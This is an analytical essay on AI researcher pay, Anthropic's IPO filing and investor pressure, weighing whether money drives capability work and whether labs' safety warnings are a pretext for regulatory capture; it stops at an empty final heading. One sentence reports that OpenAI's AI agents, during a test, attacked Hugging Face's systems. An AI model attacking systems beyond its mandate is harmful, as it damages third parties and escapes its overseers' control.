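# Money and Motive in AI Development: What Steers Researchers Toward Capability Work, and Whether Safety Arguments Serve a Bid for Control

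## What exactly is being claimed, and what would count as evidence?

A few companies, known as frontier companies, train the most capable AI models, or ones close to them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, lead this group, which also includes Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Several of their leaders warn publicly that AI could endanger humanity, yet the companies keep building it, with researchers who can earn millions of dollars a year and investors who expect a return. Critics make two accusations based on this, often together.

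The first charge is that money steers researchers toward capability work, which is research and engineering intended to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) cite a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to a single researcher, and suggest that experts on ordinary salaries may rethink their careers on seeing such sums. They worry mainly about universities. They also cite studies in which researchers accepted roughly 20 percent less pay for industry jobs that let them publish, so even these critics of high pay do not treat it as the only motive.

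The second charge is that the companies invoke the dangers of AI to justify taking control of a strategic technology, one that gives whoever controls it lasting economic or military power over others. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. (Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.) A year later Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the top AI companies were building a wall around their sector and "using the safety as the reason".

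Either charge could be true without the other. Even if AI executives mean every warning they give, a researcher choosing between a safety job at a nonprofit and a capability job at five times the pay would still feel the pull of the money, and enough such choices would tilt the whole field toward capability work. And if researchers built powerful systems purely out of curiosity, their employers' lobbyists could still use warnings of catastrophe to win rules that shut out smaller rivals. The two charges therefore need separate evidence. We can't judge whether a chief executive believes his own testimony from how much researchers earn, or work out why an engineer took the job from a cynical lobbying memo.

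### Capability work and safety work

Safety work is research and engineering meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, through their own behaviour or through misuse. Some projects are clearly either safety work or capability work, but others are both. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned raw language models into usable assistants.

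GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was trained to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a project by OpenAI's alignment team to teach the model that second skill. The team hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained the model to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a second model to estimate which answer a person would prefer, and used its scores as the reward in a further round of training.

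The new training partly succeeded as safety work. On tasks where the model should have used only the text it was given, the new version made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on bias. The training was more successful as product development. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, the contractors preferred the answers of a small model with the new training to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The reinforcement stage for the largest model took under 2 percent of the computation that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for these customers' tasks, spending on alignment was more cost-effective than training bigger models. They also noted that a model that follows instructions well is easier to misuse.

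A researcher on that team could honestly call the project safety work, and a sales manager could honestly call it a better product. This overlap can be abused. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress. So for both charges, a job title or team name is poor evidence of what someone actually does.

### How the companies raise money and pay their staff

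Most of the figures here come from Anthropic because it had to disclose its finances before listing its shares in November 2026. Its largest cost is compute, the processing power used to train, study and run AI models. In 2025 it had nearly $4.6 billion in revenue and $12.65 billion in operating expenses, including $7.33 billion for compute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

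Investors cover such gaps, and they also pay for growth. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and named safety research and more compute among the uses. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion in all and still held about $131 billion, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, were far larger, at $900.9 billion according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A company with obligations on that scale needs its revenue to keep rising steeply.

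Staff receive a salary and equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, and the equity can be worth far more than the salary. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025 and received $9.26 million in stock units, which are promises of shares, and $4.03 million in options. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it gains value as the company does. On 30 June 2026, the shares covered by all outstanding Anthropic options were worth $98.2 billion more than the holders would have to pay for them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

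Promised equity vests, meaning that employees come to own it in stages, usually on condition that they stay. Someone who resigns early forfeits whatever has not yet vested. Most of Anthropic's stock units vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's article *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

Equity of this kind gives both safety researchers and capability engineers a reason to join, stay and want the company to grow, but it does not by itself favour one kind of work over the other. The first charge therefore contains two claims that need separate proof: that money draws people into frontier companies, and that money determines what they work on once they are there. The second claim could be true because companies pay some roles more than others, or because managers fund whatever brings in revenue.

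### Three readings of a warning from someone who profits

In September 2026, two months before the share listing, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow how quickly they make models more capable. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He granted that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and mentioned that his calls for regulation had drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

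A safety argument here is any public or private appeal to the dangers of AI as a reason for a decision or policy. Someone who makes one may sincerely believe it: they have looked at the evidence, think the danger is real, and would say so even at a loss to themselves. They may instead be engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching in good faith the conclusion that suits their interests. Or they may be using the argument as a deliberate pretext because it gets them something, while not believing it or not caring whether it is true.

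Each of the three readings has supporters. The headline of a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), claimed that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition", which invites readers to infer his motive from the benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) takes the middle view. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but that good intentions are "easily warped", and he points out that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also allows that Amodei may mean well, then asks who gains.

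It is fair to ask who gains, but the answer cannot settle which reading is right. Evidence favors one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a cynic in Amodei's position would publish the essay, and an 80 percent chance that a sincere believer would. A reader who began at even odds should then put the chance of cynicism at about 53 percent, which is barely a change. These numbers are invented, but the ratio between the two probabilities must be close to one whenever someone would have reason to do the same thing out of either belief or self-interest.

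Selection also affects which views the leaders of AI companies hold. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work in AI at all. People who decided against it do not run AI companies, so those who do will mostly believe that the technology is dangerous but worth building with care, or that it is not very dangerous. Either view fits the companies' commercial interests, even if money never influenced anyone's judgement.

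A change of mind can be just as hard to interpret when the evidence and the person's interests change at the same time. Amodei wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks that mattered, but that it makes sense now. Karpf observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, which makes this a convenient time for it to want a slowdown.

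An argument may be true whatever the motive for making it. A firm that makes fire doors profits from a strict fire code, but buildings do catch fire. Amodei relied on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, during a test, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators can establish what those agents did without determining whether his shareholding influenced him. People can also distrust the companies and still think the danger is real. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk dissipates the political will to act, yet he fears catastrophe more than most of them admit to fearing it.

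The companies' opponents have interests too, so if holding a convenient view discredited Amodei, it would also discredit them. The Los Angeles Times reported that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on, agrees with President Trump that there is too much alarmism. Sacks, who complained of damage to start-ups, is a venture capitalist.

### Evidence that can tell the readings apart

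Better evidence comes from situations where the three readings, or the two charges, predict different behaviour. The simplest such evidence is pay and career records, which can show whether researchers take the higher offer, whether capability posts pay more than safety posts, and whether people wait for their equity to vest before leaving.

Private documents can help expose a pretext, because someone who is pretending should sound alarmed in public and relaxed, or merely tactical, in private. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the reverse. *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, published by Indulge Express, quotes him describing executives who choose sensible phrasing for the press and express fear in private. That is one man's testimony, and documents would be better evidence. But even private documents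 rarely separate sincere belief from motivated reasoning, since a person who has talked himself into a belief will repeat it to his colleagues.

Some public statements should count for less as evidence because the law requires them. Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages of its October filing to risks, including risks to humanity, but any company selling shares must disclose what could go wrong, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains. Thezvi, who read the same filing closely, thought it played the danger down, which a company using fear to excite investors would be unlikely to do.

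The most useful lobbying evidence comes from cases where safety and profit favour different policies. Karpf says that Amodei has only ever sought regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, and a record of support for rules that hurt Anthropic would count against that claim. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied regulatory capture in AI and found that the most common narratives in its favour were that regulation stifles innovation, that red tape is a burden, and that the national interest is at stake. A company seeking lenient treatment can use these arguments without mentioning extinction.

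Another kind of evidence is a costly signal, an act that shows belief because it would be too expensive for someone who did not hold it. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its stock begins to vest at six, so he left with none, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. If 30% of true believers would do that but only 1% of pretenders, the act favours belief by thirty to one. The evidence is somewhat weaker because he still holds shares in OpenAI, as the Free Press Journal noted in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. It is also evidence only of Coxon's own belief, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival.

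The table sets out what to expect from each kind of evidence if a charge is true, and what would weaken it.

| Evidence | If money steers researchers | If safety is a pretext for control | What would count against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and career records | Researchers follow the higher offer into capability work, and leave after vesting | Companies staff safety work thinly compared with what they say in public | Many researchers take less pay for safety work; companies fund safety work that brings in no revenue |
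| Private papers | Managers and staff choose projects for revenue or share value | Leaders voice little fear in private, or discuss danger as a tactic | Staff choose projects for other reasons; leaders voice the same fear in private, or more |
| Lobbying | Nothing direct, since researchers seldom set company policy | Companies back rules that burden rivals and resist rules that bind themselves | Companies back rules that cost them more than their rivals |
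| Costly signals | Few people give up unvested equity over their beliefs | Companies drop safety commitments once these cost sales or position | People resign at a real loss; companies keep expensive commitments while rivals do not |

Motivated reasoning is hard to classify because it would leave evidence of both sincerity and pretext. A company's private papers would match its public statements, as they would if it were sincere, but its lobbying would follow its interests, as it would if the safety arguments were a pretext. Finding both would rule out Sacks's accusation of a deliberate strategy, but not Karpf's milder one.

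## How much more does industry pay, and does the money move researchers?

The best evidence on pay comes from US government job records. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Using a database of scientific papers, they counted people as AI researchers if they had published most in AI or a neighbouring subject, such as computer vision or data science. They then looked up each author in the Census Bureau's employment records, which cover more than 95 percent of private-sector jobs. Because many people share a name, they searched only within 50 miles of the institution printed on the paper, and kept a match only if that institution had employed the person within two years of publication. They matched 63 percent of author entries this way. The method's main advantage is that people stay in the data after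 they stop publishing, as many do when they leave a university.

The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer other than a university, college or similar school, so it includes hospitals and banks as well as Google. These figures show how far AI researchers have moved out of universities, but not how many went to frontier companies.

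Top pay rose much faster in industry. In 2001, researchers at the top 1 percent mark earned $595,000 in industry and $301,000 in universities (all the study's earnings figures are in 2015 dollars). In 2021 they earned $1.94 million and $392,000. The gap grew from $294,000 to about $1.55 million, a little more than fivefold. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by only 75 percent.

Most researchers never earn sums like these. The threshold for the top 10 percent of earners rose from $236,300 to $517,300 in industry, but only from $183,500 to $185,700 in universities. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000.

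The true gap at the top is probably wider. The records include vested shares and exercised options but omit options that staff still hold and any later gains on their shares. The series also ends in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

### What happens to people who leave

Akcigit and colleagues also compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with researchers who moved from one university to another. Both groups had changed jobs, so willingness to move can't alone explain a difference between them. Three years after the move, the researchers in industry were publishing about 65 percent fewer papers and obtaining 530 percent more patents, relative to the other group. Their earnings had risen 63 percent relative to the other group's, compared with 23 percent for scientists in general who made the same move.

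Researchers who moved to industry had averaged 0.06 patents a year before the move, so even a sixfold rise leaves them with fewer than one patent every two years. On the study's averages, they had been earning roughly 37 percent less than the academics in the comparison group, probably because more of them were young. A relative gain of 63 percent would have brought them about level. The typical leaver was therefore more likely a junior academic catching up on pay than a star earning millions.

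Young researchers leave academia for industry most often. In 2021, 6.6 percent of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to industry, compared with 1.1 percent of those aged 40 or over. The rate for the younger group was 4.4 percent in 2010. About 70 percent of all researchers who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, used publication records and found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. Sanders and Schneier quote the study's estimate that a highly cited researcher about five years into a career was 100 times more likely to move in the following year than one ten years in with average citations. That ratio comes from a statistical model and compares people who differ in both age and reputation, so the difference between an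 average young researcher and an average older one must be far smaller.

Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. Other evidence on influence is mixed. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed about 150,000 computer scientists and found that those who joined the largest technology firms later published more high-impact AI papers but fewer high-impact papers in the rest of computer science. Their total output fell, and five years after the move they were publishing 57 percent less than people who had taken tenure-track university jobs. All these measures rely on published work, and companies have good reason to keep their best ideas secret, so a researcher whose papers look unoriginal may be doing inventive work that only colleagues see.

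### Offers and actual pay in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Meta began hiring for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and offered researchers at rival companies as much as $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down a package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined Meta a few months later. OpenAI responded with retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

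These are press reports of private negotiations, and the people involved disagree about them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. According to the Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received one and said the figure lumped together several kinds of pay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the offers were real, and cheap compared with the value that a company creates. None of the three was neutral, since Altman and Mann ran companies that Meta was hiring from and Stone was defending Meta.

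Company accounts are firmer evidence. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Shares made up £168 million of the total and salaries £87 million, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. The average cost per employee had roughly doubled in a year.

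OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee across its roughly 4,000 staff, according to a Wall Street Journal report that NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* summarises. That was around 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public.

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 people between July and September 2026, or roughly $322,000 each, as calculated in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. The total includes benefits and payroll taxes, and nearly two-thirds of it was stock. It excludes the company's stock units, because staff would receive those only if the share listing went ahead, and Anthropic could not record the expense until then. At the end of June, the unrecorded cost of all its equity awards was $26.8 billion,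 according to NDTV Profit. That is about $5 million for each person who worked there in September, although the filing doesn't disclose how unevenly staff share it.

The reported offers look even more unusual next to disclosed executive pay. Financial Express reported that Dario Amodei's total package for 2025 was $17.96 million, including $2.75 million for personal security. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year, more than three times as much. The comparison leaves out Amodei's founding stake in Anthropic, which is worth far more than his annual pay.

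Chinese companies are bidding for researchers too. According to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an ordinary AI researcher at a large Chinese company now regards 2 million yuan a year (somewhat under $300,000) as the minimum acceptable pay, about double the previous year's figure. One researcher in the article said a friend had turned down more than 2 million yuan from ByteDance's model team because another AI company offered over 3 million and a higher rank.

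### Did the pay cause the departures?

Pay and departures rose together, but companies gained other advantages over universities in the same years. Akcigit and colleagues point to huge datasets, specialised hardware and large-scale cloud computing, which few universities can afford. A researcher who wanted to train large neural networks had good reason to join Google even for the same salary, and would have found more colleagues there working on the same problems.

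The timing fits this explanation at least as well as it fits pay. Top industry pay began to climb steeply in the early 2010s. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which kept improving with more data and compute. After that, the share of young academics moving each year to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the share moving to other employers stayed at 2.6 percent. The large firms had the compute, but they may also have paid the most, and the study doesn't break down pay by type of firm.

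*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), an earlier paper by Jurowetzki and others, considered three explanations for researchers' moves to industry: their own wish to leave academia, the growing need for compute and data, and companies' efforts to recruit them. The paper had no salary data, so its evidence could not distinguish between them.

Miserocchi and colleagues came closer to an experiment. They wanted to know whether large firms recruit people who publish AI papers, or whether people who already want industry jobs are more likely to write them. ICLR, a leading AI conference, publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Luck plays a large part in which papers get in. When another major conference judged papers twice, reviewers in the second round rejected 60 percent of the papers accepted in the first.

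The team started with about 18,000 authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, and excluded those who already worked at one of six firms: Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. They then weighted the rejected authors to match the accepted ones on review scores, age, education and job history. Acceptance raised the chance of joining one of the six firms by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that.

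Having a paper accepted mainly makes the author more visible to recruiters, and is unlikely to make them want money or compute more. The result is therefore good evidence that demand from companies moves people who would otherwise have stayed where they were. But a job at Google brings pay, compute and colleagues together, and the study can't separate their effects.

It also found that men and women responded differently. Among students, acceptance led more men into the large firms but not into tenure-track posts, and the reverse was true for women. Firms may have tried harder to recruit the men. If they didn't, the same opportunity appealed to some people much more than to others.

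Moves between frontier companies help show how much pay matters, because researchers have plenty of compute on either side. These moves suggest that the biggest offers don't decide everything. Meta made the biggest offers, but it hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures that 宁明亮Seerning cites from the data provider People in AI, while Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent.

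This counts against the idea that researchers simply go wherever the largest offer is, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's staff put purpose before money, because they were also getting rich. In April 2026 Anthropic let selected shareholders, including employees, sell shares at $25.91 each, while the average exercise price of its outstanding options was $2.89, IBTimes UK reported. At the end of June, about half of the $98.2 billion value of those options had not yet vested, so someone who left for a Meta bonus could easily have ended up poorer.

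Money very probably explains part of the movement out of universities. The gap between top industry pay and academic salaries grew much more in AI than in other sciences, and recruiting by rich firms demonstrably draws people in. But nobody has measured how many of these researchers would have left for the compute alone.

### Trading pay for purpose

Economists treat a job as a bundle of pay and everything else about the work. Suppose a researcher prefers the work in the lower-paid of two posts, and that doing it is worth *v* dollars a year to that person. The researcher takes the lower-paid post if

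*higher pay − lower pay < v*

The economist Scott Stern found that scientists trade pay for the freedom to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), he studied biologists who had received several job offers. He compared the offers each person had received, because the ablest scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which would hide the trade in a comparison between people. Employers who let their scientists publish offered lower pay. The discount of roughly 20 percent that Sanders and Schneier cite is for this same freedom. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach found in *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014) that people differ widely in how much pay they would give up for it.

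A discount of 20 percent is small compared with the gaps in AI. At the top 1 percent mark, universities paid about 50 percent less than industry in 2001 and about 80 percent less in 2021. Someone willing to give up half their pay for academic life, but not four-fifths of it, would have stayed in 2001 and left in 2021 without becoming more interested in money. The first charge can therefore be true even if researchers aren't greedy. As the gap widens, it exceeds what more people would give up for academic work, starting with those who were already closest to leaving.

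The gap is even larger for students, relative to their income. Harvard pays its computer science doctoral students $4,205 a month, or about $50,000 a year, while their salaries at companies can easily start at $1 million, according to an article Parekh quotes in *AI*. A student willing to give up 20 percent of that salary to publish would choose an $850,000 job that allows publishing over a $1 million job that doesn't. Staying at Harvard for its own sake would mean a 95 percent cut. But students also stay because a doctorate raises their later pay, so the choice is less lopsided than these figures suggest.

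### Pay for safety work and capability work

The evidence that money draws people toward frontier companies is much stronger than the evidence that it draws them away from safety work. Neither Akcigit and colleagues nor Jurowetzki and colleagues separate safety work from capability work. In their data, a researcher who leaves a university to join Anthropic's safety staff looks the same as one who leaves to make its models more capable.

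Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* lists OpenAI's base salaries from the federal filings that US employers make when they hire foreign workers. The table gives a rough comparison of these salaries with one advertised safety post and some university figures.

| Post | Yearly pay before any shares | Shares as well? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research scientist, safety or capability | $245,000 to $685,000 | Yes | Dagens |
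| OpenAI research engineer | $210,000 to $460,000 | Yes | Dagens |
| OpenAI intelligence and investigations staff | $320,000 to $382,500 | Yes | Dagens |
| OpenAI Head of Preparedness, a senior post on AI risk | $555,000 | Yes | NDTV Profit |
| University AI researcher at the top 10 percent mark, 2021 | $185,700 (2015 dollars) | No | Akcigit and colleagues |
| Harvard computer science doctoral student | About $50,000 | No | Parekh |

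The Head of Preparedness would earn a lower salary than the best-paid research scientists, but a higher one than any research engineer in the filings. Nothing here suggests that OpenAI pays lower salaries for safety work. The comparison is weak, though, because it sets a single senior vacancy against a range that covers both kinds of scientist, and it leaves out the shares each post carries, which make up most of the pay.

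Shares also account for much of the pay gap between frontier companies and other employers of safety researchers. Universities, non-profits and government institutes have no shares to offer. If one of them matched OpenAI's base salary, its offer would still be about $1.5 million a year lower for a recruit who could expect OpenAI's average stock award.

Take a researcher to whom safety work is worth an extra $300,000 a year, and who has three offers:

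- A capability post at OpenAI pays $685,000 in salary and the average $1.5 million in stock, or $2.185 million.
- A safety post there pays $555,000 and the same stock. With the $300,000 that the work itself is worth, it comes to $2.355 million in this researcher's eyes.
- A non-profit offers safety work and, generously, the same $555,000 salary. With the $300,000 added, that comes to $855,000.

The researcher takes the safety post at OpenAI, giving up $130,000 in pay for work they value at $300,000. To compete, the non-profit would have to offer something else, such as independence, that the researcher valued at another $1.5 million a year. Even if the researcher counted the shares at half their value, because they might fall or never vest, the non-profit would still be $750,000 behind. In this example, pay determines the researcher's employer but not the choice of safety work. The $300,000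 figure and the equal stock awards for the safety and capability posts are assumptions. If the capability post came with $200,000 more in stock, the researcher would choose it instead.

The gap may be far larger for the most sought-after researchers. Four of Meta's 2025 recruits named in press reports had built models. Shengjia Zhao co-created ChatGPT, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, and Ruoming Pang oversaw AI models at Apple. 宁明亮Seerning explains that a salary of several million is a bargain for the employer, because training a frontier model can cost more than $100 million and someone who improves the method may save tens of millions in compute. This reasoning favours capability work. A safety researcher may also save the company a fortune by preventing a disaster, but that saving doesn't appear on the monthly computing bill. A safety researcher who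 could do either job could therefore give up much higher pay by staying in safety, though few people receive offers this large.

Safety researchers who join companies acquire a financial interest in the firm whose models they examine, even if they go on doing safety work. If they follow the general pattern, they also publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues argue that universities are well placed to do long-term safety research and independent evaluation, and that commercial incentives may give safety research less emphasis. They offer this as a concern, since their data can't test it.

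Anthropic itself is reportedly worried about attracting fortune-seekers. Its interviewers ask applicants how they would react if the company abandoned its AI research for safety reasons and the share price fell to zero, according to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*. One applicant, speaking anonymously, admitted answering that they would not be happy, and said they wanted to do good and also build a lasting business. The question probably screens out few people who care mainly about money, since applicants can easily guess the answer Anthropic hopes for and lose nothing by giving it. Resigning before equity vests, as Jacob Coxon did, is much stronger evidence that someone doesn't care mainly about money, because it means giving up the equity.

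## How does investors' money shape what a company works on?

Pay helps determine which company a researcher joins. Managers then decide which projects get staff and compute, and they answer to investors who have put in billions of dollars. If those investors favour capability work, they could shift a company's research toward it without anyone offering researchers more money.

### From training costs to research plans

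The argument is that training a frontier model costs more than a young company can pay out of sales, so the company raises capital from investors, who judge it by what its models can do and by the revenue they expect. Managers then turn those expectations into targets, which they use to decide which research to fund, how to divide the compute and whom to promote.

In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI expected to end the year with revenue running at more than $20 billion a year, and that it had spending commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. Spread evenly, those commitments come to $175 billion a year, almost nine times the revenue. Suppliers and investors accept such a gap only if they expect sales to multiply, which requires better models, many more users or both.

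Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It took in another $16.8 billion in the following three months, as thezvi noted. It has signed cloud contracts worth about $450 billion. Under those contracts, it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft $252 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

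One computing contract illustrates the pressure on Anthropic to keep growing. The company agreed to pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That equals 55 percent of Anthropic's average monthly revenue between July and September. Customers mostly pay by usage, while much of the infrastructure costs the same regardless of use. Slower growth could therefore leave Anthropic short of cash and at risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

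SpaceX raised about $86 billion when it listed its shares in June 2026, at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion. It builds its own AI models and also earns money from a rival's, so its shareholders gain from capability work at both companies.

About $72 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 came from an accounting rule, so the loss is weaker evidence of dependence on investors than it looks. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and the increase counted as a cost. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, by thezvi's reading, and most of the money it had raised was still in the bank. Anthropic can pay its current bills without new investment, but it needs to grow enough to meet the commitments it has signed. The money in the bank probably helped persuade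 suppliers to sign them.

There is some evidence that these expectations reach the research agenda. In thezvi's reading of the filing, which Anthropic wrote to sell shares, Anthropic's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Recursive self-improvement is capability work in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said the company was asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

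Customers also push a company to improve its models. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, which thezvi considered disappointing and blamed on models that users liked less than OpenAI's. Five customers provided a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. The risk of losing one of those customers to a better model gives managers a reason to improve their own, even without pressure from investors.

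Google and Meta are further evidence that investors can't be the whole cause of the race to build more capable models. Both compete hard in it, and both have long paid for AI research mainly out of advertising profits rather than outside capital. But investors do let companies without an advertising business compete, and on a far larger scale than sales alone would allow.

The last step, from targets to compute and promotions, has the least evidence. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic told investors that dividing its compute badly could leave it with uncompetitive models or poorly served customers. Safety researchers need the same chips, but outsiders can't tell from this warning how many they get. To test this step properly, they would need promotion records, monthly compute allocations and minutes of the meetings where executives set those allocations, all of which frontier companies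 keep private.

### A worker with two tasks

Rewards could skew a company's work even if no executive wanted them to. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied employees who have several duties, some easier to measure than others. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has reason to drill pupils for the test and spend less time on curiosity or creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

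AI research has a similar imbalance. A capability gain often shows up within weeks in benchmark scores or sales. Successful safety work may mean that an accident never happens, and nobody can easily tell who prevented it or whether it would have happened without that work.

Take a researcher who divides a 40-hour week between the two kinds of work. An hour of capability work brings *b_c* dollars in bonuses and better promotion prospects. An hour of safety work brings *b_s* dollars, plus private satisfaction worth *m* dollars. If the researcher spends *h* hours on capability work, the week is worth

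*b_c × h + (b_s + m) × (40 − h)*

Each hour moved from safety to capability work changes this total by *b_c − (b_s + m)*. This change is the same for all 40 hours, so the researcher does only capability work whenever *b_c* exceeds *b_s + m*.

Suppose *b_c* is $100, *b_s* is $40 and *m* is $50. A week of capability work is worth $4,000, a week of safety work $3,600 and an even split $3,800, so the researcher does no safety work despite valuing it highly. If *m* rose to $61, a week of safety work would be worth $4,040, and the researcher would switch all 40 hours to it.

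Hardly anyone behaves in this all-or-nothing way. The result depends on three assumptions: every hour of a task is worth as much as the one before, an hour taken from one task can always go to the other, and the researcher is free to choose. The first matters most here. Suppose instead that the first hour of safety work each week gives $90 of satisfaction, and each further hour gives $2 less. After *s* hours of safety work, another hour is worth $40 + $90 − $2*s*. The researcher stops safety work when this falls to $100, after 15 hours, and spends the other 25 on capability work. If the company raises *b_c* to $110, safety work still falls, but only by five hours, to 10.

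Work on one task can also advance the other. The human-feedback training that Ouyang and colleagues developed made OpenAI's models somewhat safer and much more useful, so a bonus for usefulness would have encouraged that project.

Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that a company that cares about two tasks but can measure only one may do better to pay a flat salary than to reward the measurable task. It can also put the tasks in separate jobs, so that a bonus for one doesn't draw effort away from the other. Frontier companies have separate safety teams, which protects safety researchers' time. But an executive still has to divide staff and compute between the teams, and if that executive is judged by revenue, they have an incentive to favor the teams that bring it in.

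Shares give ordinary staff almost no reason to prefer one project to another, but they matter much more for the founders, who set the research agenda. Suppose an employee holds $5 million in shares in a company worth $2 trillion, the top of the range that the Los Angeles Times gave for Anthropic before it listed. If the employee's work adds $1 million to the company's value, their shares gain $2.50. Dario Amodei held about 245 million shares, according to Financial Express, or roughly 1.4 percent of the company, so the same work would make him about $14,000 richer.

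### Which safety work does the market pay for?

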